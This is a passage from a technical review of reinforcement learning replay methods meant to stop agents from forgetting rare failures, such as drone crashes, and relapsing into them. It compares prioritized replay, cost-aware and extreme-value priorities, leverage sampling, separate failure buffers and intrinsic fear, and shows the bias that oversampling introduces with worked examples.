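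Churn could send a drone back to the shortcut while the crash is still in its buffer. But churn was weaker where the best action's estimated value was well above the second best's. Right after a crash with L = 10,000, the long route's estimated value is far above the shortcut's, so churn alone is unlikely to reverse the choice. Once drift has narrowed that gap, a single update may reverse it.

Another possible cause is overestimation. Q-learning uses the maximum of several noisy value estimates, which tends to select those that are too high. This could speed up the return to a dangerous action, but the Pong agent relapsed without using a maximum over action values, so overestimation is not necessary for the cycle. *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common remedy for overestimation, Double DQN, in which one network chooses the action and another estimates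 its value.

Lipton and colleagues considered whether off-policy learning was the cause. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. They tested expected SARSA, a variant that replaces the maximum over action values with their average under the current policy, and the failures continued. This is evidence against off-policy learning as the cause, but only weak evidence about overestimation, because the average is almost the same as the maximum when the agent nearly always takes its highest-valued action.

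The Adventure Seeker agents repeatedly recovered a good policy, and the Pong agent's probability of a forbidden action repeatedly fell back to near zero. These agents could still learn, but did not retain what they had learned. Networks can lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, after long training. That would explain why an agent cannot learn from a crash, but not why it forgets what it learned. Loss of plasticity might still slow each recovery and so lead to more failures per cycle.

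### Do current algorithms still forget?

Recent studies still find forgetting, even in an agent that keeps all its data. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid-world tasks in sequence. This algorithm learns a world model that predicts what will happen next, then uses simulated experience from that model to train a separate network, the actor. In all three runs, the agent lost much of its skill at the second task, with final scores of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 against a pass mark of 0.6. Because the old data was kept, the world model could still distinguish which steps in that task earned a reward, but the actor no longer used this knowledge.

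Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained the actor on imagined experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not reliably restore the skill in any of the three runs, but imitating the best imagined attempts restored it in all three. Only one of the four tasks had a deadly hazard, a strip of lava with a gap in it, and the agent kept its skill at that task, scoring about 0.94. But that was the third task, so the agent had less time to forget it.

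Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested whether agents could stay safe and also retain old skills. In one task, a simulated running robot lost or regained a leg every million steps and incurred a cost whenever it exceeded a speed limit. Forgetting here is the reward lost on returning to an earlier condition, as a share of the reward gained through training:

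| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with no safety constraint | 2,079 | 24% | 7,368 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 1,536 | 59% | 496 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 1,554 | 28% | 831 |
| PPO with a damped multiplier | 1,488 | 24% | 577 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 18% | 393 |

Safe EWC, the researchers' own method, subtracts costs from the reward and penalizes changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. It did best on cost here, but in a robot-arm task where the agent had to avoid tipping over a coffee mug, it succeeded only 14% of the time, compared with 89% for PPO. It also needs a signal when one task ends and another begins, and a drone that gradually stops crashing gets no such signal. The forgetting measure uses reward, so it does not show whether the agents forgot the speed limit itself.

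The researchers changed the task in all three 2026 experiments, whereas in the cycle that Lipton and colleagues described, the task stays the same and the agent's own success removes failures from its data. The new results therefore make relapses plausible in current algorithms, but they don't measure how often a rare failure returns. According to Panahi and colleagues, nearly all algorithms that learn from replay still use much the same buffer, which keeps the latest million transitions and samples them uniformly.

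## How can replay keep rare failures in the training data?

An agent using a standard replay buffer, with minibatches of 32 and one update every four steps, replays a crash about eight times on average before the buffer discards it. A designer can change how often the agent samples stored failures, how long the buffer keeps them, or both. The best-known method changes only how often the agent samples them.

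### Drawing surprising transitions more often

*Prioritized Experience Replay* proposes replaying a transition more often if the network predicts it badly. The priority p of a transition is its absolute TD error plus a small constant, and the probability of drawing transition i is

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α

where the sum runs over the whole buffer. At α = 0, every transition is equally likely. At α = 1, doubling the priority doubles the probability. A value of 0.6 worked best in the paper's Atari experiments. New transitions have no TD error yet, so they enter with the highest priority in the buffer. Whenever the agent replays a transition, the algorithm updates its priority to the new error.

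Suppose a buffer of 100,000 transitions contains ten failures with a TD error of 2,000, and all other transitions have an error of 1. Since 2,000^0.6 is about 95.6, the agent draws each failure about 96 times as often as any other transition. The failures' share of all draws is

10 × 95.6 / (10 × 95.6 + 99,990) ≈ 0.95%

Under uniform sampling it would be 0.01%. The result depends heavily on how the designer turns errors into priorities:

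| Sampling method | Failures' share of draws | Minibatches of 32 with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| TD error, α = 0.6 | 0.95% | 26% |
| TD error, α = 1 | 17% | 99.7% |
| Rank of TD error, α = 0.7 | 3.9% | 72% |
| TD error clipped at 1, any α | 0.01% | 0.3% |

The paper's rank-based version sorts the buffer by TD error and gives the transition at rank k a priority of 1/k. This prevents one faulty reading with an enormous error from dominating the draws, but the size of a failure's error then affects its priority only through its rank, so the ten failures would get 3.9% of the draws whether their errors were 2,000 or 2.

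The paper suggests that its two versions may have performed about equally well because the Atari agents clipped their TD errors. If a designer computes priorities from errors clipped at 1, a crash with a penalty of 2,000 has the same priority as an ordinary transition with an error of 1.

On Atari, prioritized replay improved the scores of a standard deep Q-network in 41 of 49 games. The median score, on a scale where a human player gets 100%, rose from 48% to 106%. A small test with handwritten digits is closer to the problem of rare failures. The researchers removed 99% of the training examples of five digits and kept the test set balanced. Prioritized sampling, without any information about the imbalance, did nearly as well as uniform sampling that multiplied errors on the scarce digits by 100.

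### Why a learned failure loses its priority

As the network learns to predict a transition, the TD error shrinks and the transition's priority falls. For example, if a drone always crashes when it flies at a certain wall, the network will predict the crash almost perfectly after enough replays, and the error might fall to 0.01. With α = 0.6, the agent then draws this crash about one-sixteenth as often as a transition with an error of 1. If the buffer holds 100,000 transitions and the agent trains on one minibatch every four steps, the agent has a 60% chance of never replaying that crash again before the buffer overwrites it.

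The crash's priority also doesn't rise when the network starts to forget it. The agent recalculates a transition's TD error only when it draws that transition, so the estimated value of flying at the wall can drift upward while the stored error stays at 0.01. If the agent draws the crash again, the large new error restores its priority. Prioritized replay can therefore correct the estimate, but only if the crash is still in the buffer and the agent draws it in time.

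Unpredictable failures, such as a crash on the drone's shortcut, keep their high priority. With L = 10,000, even a network that has learned the correct value of −10 has a TD error of 9,980 on every crash and 20 on every safe trip, so prioritized replay will always sample a crash about 42 times as often as a safe trip. Random noise also keeps its priority, which is why prioritized replay sampled faulty sensor readings more often in the Delft experiments.

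Oversampling also biases the value estimates, so the algorithm multiplies each update by an importance weight:

wᵢ = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

Here N is the number of transitions in the buffer. The exponent β starts at 0.4 and rises to 1 by the end of training. Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores*, point out that full correction cancels the rebalancing exactly. If gᵢ is the update that transition i would cause, the average update at β = 1 is

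Σ P(i) × gᵢ / (N × P(i)) = (1/N) × Σ gᵢ

which is the average update under uniform sampling. In the buffer with ten failures, each failure has about 15 times its uniform influence at β = 0.4 and exactly its uniform influence at β = 1. The extra emphasis on failures therefore disappears late in training, when a competent agent has the fewest of them.

With full correction, the agent still benefits because it makes about 96 small updates from a failure where uniform sampling would make one large update. The small updates disturb the network less, which makes learning smoother without giving failures more weight.

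*Prioritized Experience Replay* suggests correcting outdated priorities with a bonus that grows the longer a transition goes without being replayed. The researchers also tried giving positive TD errors more priority than negative ones of the same size, on the theory that outcomes that are better than expected are more informative. The results were inconclusive, and in a hazardous task this weighting would give crashes lower priority.

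Saxena and Scheinker report that prioritized replay's gains on Atari have not carried over consistently to robot control, where it often does no better than uniform sampling. It did help in both drone-team tasks described earlier.

### Priorities that take cost into account

An agent that counts costs separately from rewards has a TD error for each. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) used both to train a simulated car on recorded city traffic. The cost was based on the risk to everyone on the road, estimated from the probability of a collision and the harm it would do. It was usually close to zero, with occasional spikes, so uniform replay rarely sampled dangerous moments.

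They set the priority of a transition to

p = ω_r × |δ_r| + ω_c × |δ_c|

where δ_r is the reward error and δ_c the cost error. The weights depend on the ratio ρ = |δ_r| / |δ_c|, limited to between 0.2 and 5:

ω_r = ρ / (1 + ρ), ω_c = 1 / (1 + ρ)

The larger error gets the larger weight, up to five-sixths. A transition with a reward error of 1 and a cost error of 10 has a priority of 8.5. With the same reward error and a cost error close to zero, the priority is about 0.8.

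A driver can learn from this cost without crashing, because a near miss also carries a high estimated risk. The formula would add little for a drone whose only cost is 1 for a crash. The priorities also depend on the units of risk. If the designer measured risk from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, cost errors would dominate far more of the priorities. The priorities still come from prediction errors, so they fall once the network has learned to predict the risk.

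*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces EVO, an algorithm that bases replay priorities on how extreme an outcome is. EVO also changes the constraint. Most constrained methods keep the average cost per episode below a limit d. EVO requires the average plus a safety margin, calculated from the worst outcomes, to stay below d.

To do this, it collects the costs that exceed the average and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it. According to extreme value theory, the excess over a sufficiently high threshold approximately follows this distribution for a wide range of random quantities. The fit gives a scale σ and a shape ξ, where a larger ξ means a heavier tail. If m of n recorded costs exceed the average, the margin is

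(σ/ξ) × [(1 − ν × n/m)^(−ξ) − 1]

The designer chooses ν, the additional fraction of outcomes that the constraint should cover. If 40 of 100 episodes cost more than average and ν is 0.36, the constraint applies to the 96th percentile of costs. With σ = 5 and ξ = 0.2, the margin is 14.6, so the average cost must stay below 10.4 to meet a limit of 25.

EVO sets each transition's replay priority to the sum of two quantile levels, one for cost and one for reward. For example, a cost higher than 99% of the fitted tail has a level of 0.99. Very costly transitions and very rewarding ones are therefore replayed more often. A transition with an extreme cost can keep a high priority even after the network has learned to predict that cost. A single enormous cost cannot dominate the sampling, because quantile levels cannot exceed 1.

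However, EVO can lose information about old failures in another way. To get enough data for the fit, it reuses costs recorded under earlier policies. It multiplies each cost by the ratio of the action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. When the agent has stopped taking a dangerous action, this ratio is close to zero, and so is the adjusted cost of the old failure.

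Gao and colleagues tested EVO on eight simulated tasks, with six runs of ten million steps each. In the navigation tasks, the untrained agent exceeded the cost limit, but EVO soon brought the average cost below the limit and kept it there. They scored each method by dividing its average return by the share of episodes that broke the limit, plus a small constant. EVO had the best score in seven tasks and almost tied with Saute RL in the eighth. Its lead was large in some navigation tasks (in one, 0.275 against 0.192 for the next best method) but tiny in several tasks with a speed limit (in one, 0.233 against 0.231).

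Removing the replay priorities lowered performance. The policy update uses only fresh data, so the priorities must help indirectly, perhaps by improving the value estimates. Costs in these tasks also build up during an episode, which gives the algorithm a range of bad outcomes to fit, and in one task it worked with as few as ten samples. If every crash instead cost exactly 1, all crashes would exceed the average by the same amount and there would be no tail to model.

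### Replaying unusual situations

Saxena and Scheinker ignore rewards, costs and prediction errors altogether. They score each transition by its statistical leverage, a measure of how far a data point lies from the rest of the dataset. If x is the list of a transition's features, and μ and S are the mean and covariance of the features in the buffer, the score is

ℓ = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ) / (N − 1)

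For a single feature, this score is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean, divided by N − 1. Using every feature weakens the signal because most of them have nothing to do with the rare event, so by default Saxena and Scheinker score only the feature with the highest excess kurtosis. Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature's standardized values, minus 3, and it rises sharply when a small group of points lies far from the rest. Saxena and Scheinker draw part of each minibatch according to the scores and the rest uniformly.

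How much this helps depends on how different the rare transitions look. Suppose the routine and rare groups have the same spread s and their centers are a distance Δ apart. If the agent draws half its data by leverage, the rare group's share rises by a factor of at most

1 + Δ² / (2s²)

The factor is 51 at ten standard deviations but only 1.5 at one. With a factor of 51, the ten failures in a buffer of 100,000 would make up about 0.5% of the draws, roughly half their share under prioritized replay with α = 0.6. Making the failures rarer does not raise this ceiling.

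The first learning test used a grid world with a large main room containing the goal and a small side room connected by a corridor. Only 5% of the 40,000 recorded transitions came from the corridor and the side room. After training with uniform sampling, the agent reached the goal from 88% of the squares in this rare region. Prioritized replay raised this to 89% and leverage sampling to 94%. The best version, which drew three-quarters of its data evenly from the most unusual tenth of the buffer, reached 99%, but the error in its value estimates for the main room was nearly three times as large as with uniform sampling.

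In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to push a disk to a goal. In 950 recorded episodes the direct path was clear, and in 35 an obstacle forced a detour. The detour episodes were unusual because of where the goal lay relative to the disk and the obstacle, not because of any single position of the arm, disk or goal. Scores for single transitions mostly picked out extreme arm positions, which occurred in both kinds of episode.

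Saxena and Scheinker then divided the episodes into windows of 24 steps. They described each window by the position of the goal and its direction and distance from the disk. Half the training data came from the most unusual tenth of these windows:

| Sampling method | Success on detours | Detour share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.49 | 7% |
| Prioritized replay | 0.51 | 8% |
| Scores for single transitions, four versions | 0.38–0.51 | 10–13% |
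| Scores for windows | 0.69 | 22% |
| Half from labeled detours | 0.74 | 50% |

The window scores produced most of the improvement possible with perfect labels, and success on the direct paths stayed at 100%. But the researchers had to choose a description that made detours stand out, which is hard to do for a failure nobody has analyzed. A drone about to hit a power line may have an ordinary speed, tilt and altitude, so the description would have to include its position relative to the line.

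Leverage also does not distinguish dangerous situations from harmless ones. A single drone landing on an unusually high roof may score higher than a crash at a normal altitude. Both experiments used fixed datasets in which the rare cases made up 5% to 7% of the data. They did not test how well the method finds a few crashes among hundreds of thousands of transitions, or whether it prevents relapses in an agent that keeps collecting data.

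### Separate buffers for safe and unsafe experience

If the agent can recognize a failure when it happens, it can store the failure in a separate buffer, where routine transitions cannot overwrite it. This takes very little memory. In the earlier example of ten-second flights with one crash in 500, saving the last 25 steps before each crash means keeping about one transition in 10,000.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) split the replay buffer into safe and unsafe parts to prevent forgetting. Their agent had significantly fewer catastrophes than one with an ordinary buffer, and they credited the split. But their agent also had a network that blocked actions it predicted to be dangerous, so the experiment does not show whether the split or the network reduced the catastrophes.

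Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, used separate buffers to train a safety critic for a simulated four-legged robot. The critic predicts whether the robot will avoid failure for the next H steps. They chose a horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, because a robot often stumbles several steps before it falls. Training repeats this cycle:

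1. The robot walks, and the algorithm labels each recorded state unsafe if a failure followed within H steps and safe otherwise.
2. Safe and unsafe states go into separate buffers.
3. The algorithm draws a fixed share of each minibatch from each buffer, however rare failures have become.
4. The critic learns to predict the labels. An unsafe state n steps before the failure has a weight of γⁿ, so states closer to the failure count more.
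5. The policy trains only on the latest data, with PPO.

The critic also corrects the robot's actions. Let h be its safety score for the current state, h′ its score for the next one and h_min a safety margin. The filter changes the proposed action as little as possible to satisfy

h′ ≥ h − κ(h − h_min)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. If h = 2, h_min = 1 and κ = 0.1, the score may fall by at most 0.1 in one step. The filter relaxes this condition when several critics, trained separately, disagree about the state. An extra training term encourages the policy to propose actions that need little correction.

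Ju and colleagues tested the robot with random errors in its actions and with sudden pushes, on flat and uneven ground. With frequent action errors, a robot trained with ordinary PPO almost always failed, while theirs still completed a large share of episodes. Theirs also succeeded more often than a robot whose filter looked only one step ahead. A horizon of 50 steps generally worked worse than one of 25, because the critic was harder to train and often became too cautious.

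These tests compare complete systems, so they do not show how much the separate buffers contributed. Only the critic learns directly from the stored failures. The policy learns about them through the corrections to its actions, so it may still drift toward dangerous actions if someone removes the filter.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues developed a similar method, called intrinsic fear, to stop the relapses they had found in Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole. It uses a separate store of failures to change the Q-network's own training. They also train a fear model F, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within k steps, where k is the "fear radius".

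When a catastrophe happens, the algorithm adds the last k states before it to a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode to a safe buffer. After every step, the fear model trains on a minibatch with half its states from each buffer. This keeps old failures in its training data however rarely the agent now fails, though balanced sampling also makes F higher than the true probability of failure. The Q-network continues to sample uniformly from its ordinary buffer, but with a lower target:

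y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′)

The fear factor λ scales the penalty. With λ = 40, the value used in Adventure Seeker, a next state with a fear model output of 0.3 lowers the target by 12. A catastrophe has a target of r − λ.

The penalty changes the objective, so the agent might learn to avoid states it should visit. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward this can lose. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy is in a danger state at most a fraction ε of the time. Then the optimal policy under the penalty earns an average reward per step at most λε below the best possible.

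The proof compares the two policies under the penalized reward. The penalty lowers the best ordinary policy's reward by at most λε. The policy that is optimal with the penalty earns at least as much penalized reward, and removing the penalty cannot lower its reward, so it loses at most λε of ordinary reward per step. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. With λ = 40 and the same ε, it could be as high as 0.4, and once ε exceeds 2.5% the bound is greater than the maximum reward and no longer limits the loss.

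The theorem gives a useful guarantee for an agent whose best policy stays away from danger, but not for the drone with L = 2,000, which should take the shortcut on every trip despite an occasional crash. If the fear model rates the shortcut as dangerous, the best policy incurs the penalty on every trip, which could make the drone avoid the better route. A second theorem shows that the loss from errors in the fear model shrinks as its training data grow, but when failures are rare, those data contain few examples of danger.

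In Adventure Seeker, all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 episodes. Results on the Atari games, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe, were mixed. In Asteroids, the agents with intrinsic fear scored more points and lost fewer lives than ordinary deep Q-networks. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary network never scored within the time allowed, while those with intrinsic fear learned quickly. In Seaquest, they scored more but lost lives about as often, though Lipton and colleagues noted that they seemed to lose fewer lives early on and later to accept more losses in exchange for points.

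### Five steps of warning or twenty

The fear radius made a large difference in Cart-Pole. With a radius of 5, some agents ran for millions of steps with only a few hundred failures, compared with the 4,000 to 5,000 typical of an ordinary deep Q-network, but others failed many times. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model gave a high probability of danger only for the last five moves, when the agent could no longer save the pole. In the successful runs, it often gave probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, so the warning was more gradual.

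Lipton and colleagues therefore increased the radius to 20. Some states then appeared in both buffers, because similar positions led to failure only some of the time. But early in training, every Cart-Pole episode lasted fewer than 20 steps, so the algorithm labeled every state dangerous and learning became unstable. They solved this by gradually raising the fear factor from zero over the first million steps.

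The right radius depends on how early the agent must act. For a drone that needs 15 steps to turn away from a power line, a radius of 5 marks only states where it is too late to avoid the line. A radius of 500 covers a whole ten-second flight, including takeoff.

### Why replaying catastrophes was not enough

Lipton and colleagues found that replaying catastrophes more often did not improve a deep Q-network without a fear model. This casts doubt on every method that only changes how often an agent sees its failures. The researchers concluded that the agent needs to learn about the dangerous states that lead up to a failure.

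One likely reason is that Q-learning passes information backward one step at a time. Replaying the final transition of a crash teaches the network that the last action was bad. To lower the value of the state before it, the agent must also replay the transition that led there, and so on back to the last point where it could have turned away. If the agent oversamples only the final transition, the other 14 transitions in a 15-step approach remain as rare as before. The fear model instead labels all of these states at once.

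The maximum in the Q-learning target can also keep the value of a dangerous state too high. Suppose the drone is too close to the power line to escape, and the network correctly assigns a low value to flying straight ahead but wrongly assigns a high value to turning left. The maximum uses the value of turning left, so training doesn't lower the values of the steps that led there. The fear penalty applies to the state itself, so the mistaken value for turning left doesn't remove it.

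*Prioritized Experience Replay* suggests speeding up the backward flow without labels by also raising the priority of the transition just before one that causes a large update. A designer could similarly replay the whole approach to a crash instead of only its last step. Neither method would correct a wrong value for an action the agent has not tried.

There is still little evidence that danger labels are necessary. Lipton and colleagues mention their failed attempt at oversampling only briefly and give no numbers. Oversampling may have failed because the repeated transitions carried so little information about how bad a failure was. In both toy tasks, failure only ended the episode, whereas the agents with intrinsic fear received an additional penalty of λ. A fairer test would give the ordinary network the same penalty, replay the last 20 steps before each failure more often, and keep those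 steps permanently in the buffer. If the network still relapsed, the case for a separate fear model would be much stronger.

### What the methods need to know

Methods that know more about failures can preserve them more reliably:

| Method | What it needs | Emphasis on a failure once the network predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritized replay | TD errors | Falls |
| Separate reward and cost errors | A cost signal | Falls |
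| EVO | Costs that vary in size | Can remain, but may fall as the policy changes |
| Leverage | Features that make the failure look unusual | Remains while the failure looks unusual |
| Safe and unsafe buffers | A failure detector and a horizon | Remains at a fixed share |
| Intrinsic fear | A failure detector and a fear radius | Remains at half of the fear model's data |

A failure detector only has to recognize a failure after it has happened. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an impact sensor in a self-driving car. For many machines, detecting failures afterward is much easier than listing every dangerous situation in advance, so a reserved store is the more dependable choice. Prioritized replay is more useful when nobody can say which events matter, or when the agent still needs to learn from rare successes.

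A detector is harder to build if the damage appears late. A hard landing might crack a drone's frame, causing it to break 50 flights later. The algorithm would label the last seconds of the final flight dangerous and the hard landing safe. The drone must also transmit its data before it is destroyed, or the store will lack the steps that matter most.

Labeling the steps before a failure helps only if those steps show signs of it. Lipton and colleagues expect their method to work poorly in tasks where one action can cause a catastrophe from any state. If a sudden gust brings down a drone during normal flight, the danger buffer fills with states from ordinary flight, and the agent learns to fear states that are no more dangerous than the rest.

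## Does replaying failures more often distort what the agent learns?

An agent can replay a dangerous situation more often while keeping its good and bad outcomes in their true proportions, or it can replay only the bad outcomes more often, which changes the values it learns. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026) point out in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* that prioritized replay normally does both at once.

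They group all stored transitions that have the same state and action. If uᵢ is the priority of transition i raised to the power α, U(g) the total for its group and U the total for the buffer, the probability of drawing transition i is

P(i) = [U(g) / U] × [uᵢ / U(g)]

The first factor determines how often the agent trains on this state and action, and the second determines which recorded outcome it uses each time.

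### Oversampling situations and oversampling outcomes

Suppose the drone flies the shortcut on 1% of its trips, and the designer raises the shortcut's share of replay to 50%. As long as one in 500 replayed shortcut trips is a crash, the drone with L = 2,000 still learns the correct value of 6. If it stores values in a table, it just learns the shortcut's value sooner. If it uses a neural network, its estimates for the shortcut become more accurate, but its other estimates may become less accurate.

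Now suppose 10% of the replayed shortcut trips are crashes. The learned value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (10 − 2,000) = −190

If a share q of the replayed shortcut trips are crashes, the drone learns a value of 10 − q × L for the shortcut. Replaying crashes 50 times as often as they happen has the same effect as multiplying the penalty L by 50. The drone switches to the long route once q exceeds 0.25%, only 1.25 times the true crash rate, because the shortcut's learned value then drops below 5.

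A factor such as wind is part of the situation if the agent can observe it, and otherwise part of the outcome. Suppose another route is worth 10 in calm weather and −20 in wind, and the wind blows on one day in ten. A drone with a wind sensor can learn both values even if half its training data comes from windy trips. A drone without a sensor should learn the average, 7, but would learn −5 from the same data.

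Replaying the steps before a crash raises the same difficulty. A store that keeps only approaches that ended in a crash leaves out the flights that reached the same dangerous point and turned away, so replaying it oversamples crashes as well as dangerous situations. *Dynamic Residual Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Safety-Critical Scenarios Decision-Making* (2025) mostly avoids this by replaying driving data in proportion to a risk score based on measures such as the time to collision. To the extent that the score describes the situation and not how it turned out, the method replays both near misses and collisions more often.

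*Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) selects by outcome instead. It trains a network to predict collisions on batches in which half the trajectories end in one. If a fraction c of all trajectories end in a collision, and a state truly leads to one with probability p, the odds in the balanced data are

p / (1 − p) × (1 − c) / c

With c = 2%, a state with a true risk of 10% appears to have a risk of 84%. The network still ranks the states in the same order, so it can serve as an alarm if someone sets the threshold using data with the true proportions, but its output can't be read as a probability. The paper introduced balanced batches because a car that drives almost at random collides so often that it can learn to be too cautious. Balancing reduces the share of collisions in the batches at that stage but increases it later,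 so the bias changes direction during training.

Ju and colleagues also say they store unsafe states separately to improve calibration and miss fewer dangers. Training on a fixed share of failures helps reduce missed dangers, but it calibrates the predictions to the failure rate in the training data rather than the rate in real operation.

### Correcting the value with importance weights

An importance weight is the true frequency of an outcome divided by its frequency in the training data. For the drone with 10% crashes in its shortcut data, the weights are

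crash: 0.002 / 0.1 = 0.02

safe trip: 0.998 / 0.9 ≈ 1.109

Multiplying each update by its weight brings the value back to the truth:

0.9 × 1.109 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.02 × (−1,990) ≈ 9.98 − 3.98 = 6

Even with this correction, oversampling failures makes the updates steadier. With the estimate held fixed, a single weighted reward has a standard deviation of about 15, compared with 89 under uniform sampling.

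But the weights cannot make up for a small number of distinct failures. Suppose the drone has flown the shortcut 500 times and weights the data to match that record. It has a 37% chance of having recorded no crashes, which gives the shortcut a corrected value of 10, a 37% chance of one crash, which gives 6, and an 18% chance of two, which gives 2. With two crashes, it rejects the shortcut, even though that is the better route, however often it replays them. The correction removes the bias that replay introduced, but the estimate still varies with the number of crashes recorded. A neural network may also memorize the details of a single crash that it replays thousands of times, instead of learning what crashes have in common.

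Weights can also add noise when replay draws an important transition too rarely. In the previous section's example, prioritized replay draws a well-predicted crash one-sixteenth as often as an ordinary transition. Full correction makes each update from that crash 16 times as large relative to its error, so the crash has little effect on learning for a long time and then a sudden one.

The agent's memory may also misrepresent the true frequencies. Suppose the drone has flown the shortcut 10,000 times and keeps all 20 crashes, but only the latest 1,000 safe trips. Crashes then make up about 2% of its memory, and correcting toward uniform sampling gives a value of −29. To recover the correct value, the drone must also keep a count of all its trips and crashes. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof similarly note that their correction restores the frequencies in the buffer, which match the real ones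 only if the buffer is representative.

### Sampling more often is a change of loss function

A loss function determines how strongly an error of a given size affects training. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, proved that any change in sampling has the same average effect as some change in the loss. If a transition has priority pr(i), drawing it by priority gives the same average update as drawing uniformly and multiplying its update by

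pr(i) / average priority

A designer needs to know the loss to judge a replay scheme. For example, sampling transitions in proportion to the size of their error and taking equal-sized steps gives an average update in the same direction as uniform sampling with a squared loss.

The squared loss is the usual choice because it is smallest at the average outcome, which is what a Q-value should be. Prioritized replay with a squared loss acts like uniform sampling with the error raised to the power

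k = 2 + α × (1 − β)

where α sets the strength of prioritization and β the strength of the importance weights. Without full correction, the power is greater than 2, and the estimate moves from the average toward the extremes. For the drone, the estimate q settles where the pull of safe trips equals the pull of crashes:

0.998 × (10 − q)^(k−1) = 0.002 × (q + 1,990)^(k−1)

With α = 0.6 and L = 2,000, this gives:

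| Training method | Power of the error | Learned value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform replay, squared loss | 2 | 6 |
| Prioritized replay, no correction (β = 0) | 2.6 | −30 |
| Prioritized replay, partial correction (β = 0.4) | 2.36 | −11 |
| Prioritized replay, full correction (β = 1) | 2 | 6 |
| Uniform replay, absolute loss | 1 | 10 |

The absolute loss gives the median outcome, which for the shortcut is a safe trip.

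Fujimoto and colleagues used the theorem to design a corrected form of prioritized replay. It drops the importance weights, gives every transition a priority of at least 1, and uses the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors. They also derived a loss that has the same average effect under uniform sampling. On five simulated robot tasks, they found no meaningful difference between the two versions. In the hardest task, a walking humanoid, ordinary prioritized replay lowered the average score from 6,438 to 5,629, while the new loss with uniform sampling raised it to 8,266, so the benefit there came from the loss rather than the sampling. In ten Atari games, the sampling itself seemed to matter. Compared with ordinary prioritized replay, the corrected replay did better in nine games, but the uniform version did worse in six.

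The correction removes the bias toward outliers, but a rare crash is an outlier the drone needs to account for. With α = 0.6, the corrected method would give the shortcut a value of about 9.8 at L = 2,000 and 9.5 at L = 10,000, where the true value is −10. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that an estimate between the mean and the median can be more robust. Such an estimate is reasonable when large errors are mostly noise, but dangerous when they come from real, serious failures.

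### Prioritized replay also exaggerates rare gains

Uncorrected prioritized replay made the drone cautious only because its rare outcome is a loss. In one of Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof's tests, a safe action always gives a reward of 2, while a risky one gives 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The risky action's average reward is 1, but at α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the formula above gives it a value of 3.3, so the agent would prefer it. The average score during training was 1.59 with prioritized replay and 1.97 with uniform replay. As training went on, β rose toward 1, and by the end both agents had learned to take the safe action.

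They then tested rare losses in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. During training, they subtracted 30 from 2% of all positive rewards and added about 0.6 to the rest, so the average stayed the same. At β = 0.4, the agent would value a reward of 1 changed this way at slightly below zero, so it would have no reason to score.

Their remedy uses prioritized replay only to choose a state and action, then picks one of the recorded outcomes at random. Screens rarely repeat exactly, so they grouped similar ones with a separately trained network. Average scores over training, measured in the normal games, were:

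| Game | Uniform replay | Prioritized replay | Prioritized, with outcomes at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 22.1 | 6.7 | 22.8 |
| Breakout | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| Freeway | 49.1 | 1.8 | 38.6 |
| Seaquest | 26.7 | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| Space Invaders | 73.9 | 19.6 | 75.6 |

Distorted outcome proportions are a likely cause of the collapse in four games, because restoring the proportions undid most of it. But this correction did not clearly beat uniform replay in any game except possibly Breakout, and it did worse in Freeway. In two of the three simpler tasks, full importance weighting closed almost all of the gap without grouping. The researchers also chose learning rates on the unaltered games, so prioritized replay might have performed better with rates tuned for rare losses.

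### Replaying the worst outcomes on purpose

Other researchers treat the distortion as a tool. Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, analyzed Q-learning in which a share v of updates comes from replay and the rest from new experience. They proved that the values converge if the replay probabilities settle to fixed limits, the learning rate falls suitably and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The values it reaches are correct for an altered environment. Suppose an outcome, meaning a next state and reward, has a true probability p after some action. Let w be the probability that a replay draws this outcome, and W the probability that it draws any outcome of that action in that state. The agent then learns as if the outcome's probability were

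p′ = [(1 − v) × p + v × w] / [(1 − v) + v × W]

If replay never draws the action, w and W are zero and the true probability remains.

Szlak and Shamir chose w to make the agent avoid variable rewards. Their scheme replays each state-action pair in proportion to the variance of its reward. It then selects one of the distinct rewards recorded for that pair, choosing reward r with probability proportional to e^(−βr), where β now controls the preference for bad outcomes. They used β = 5, so the scheme almost always replays the worst reward.

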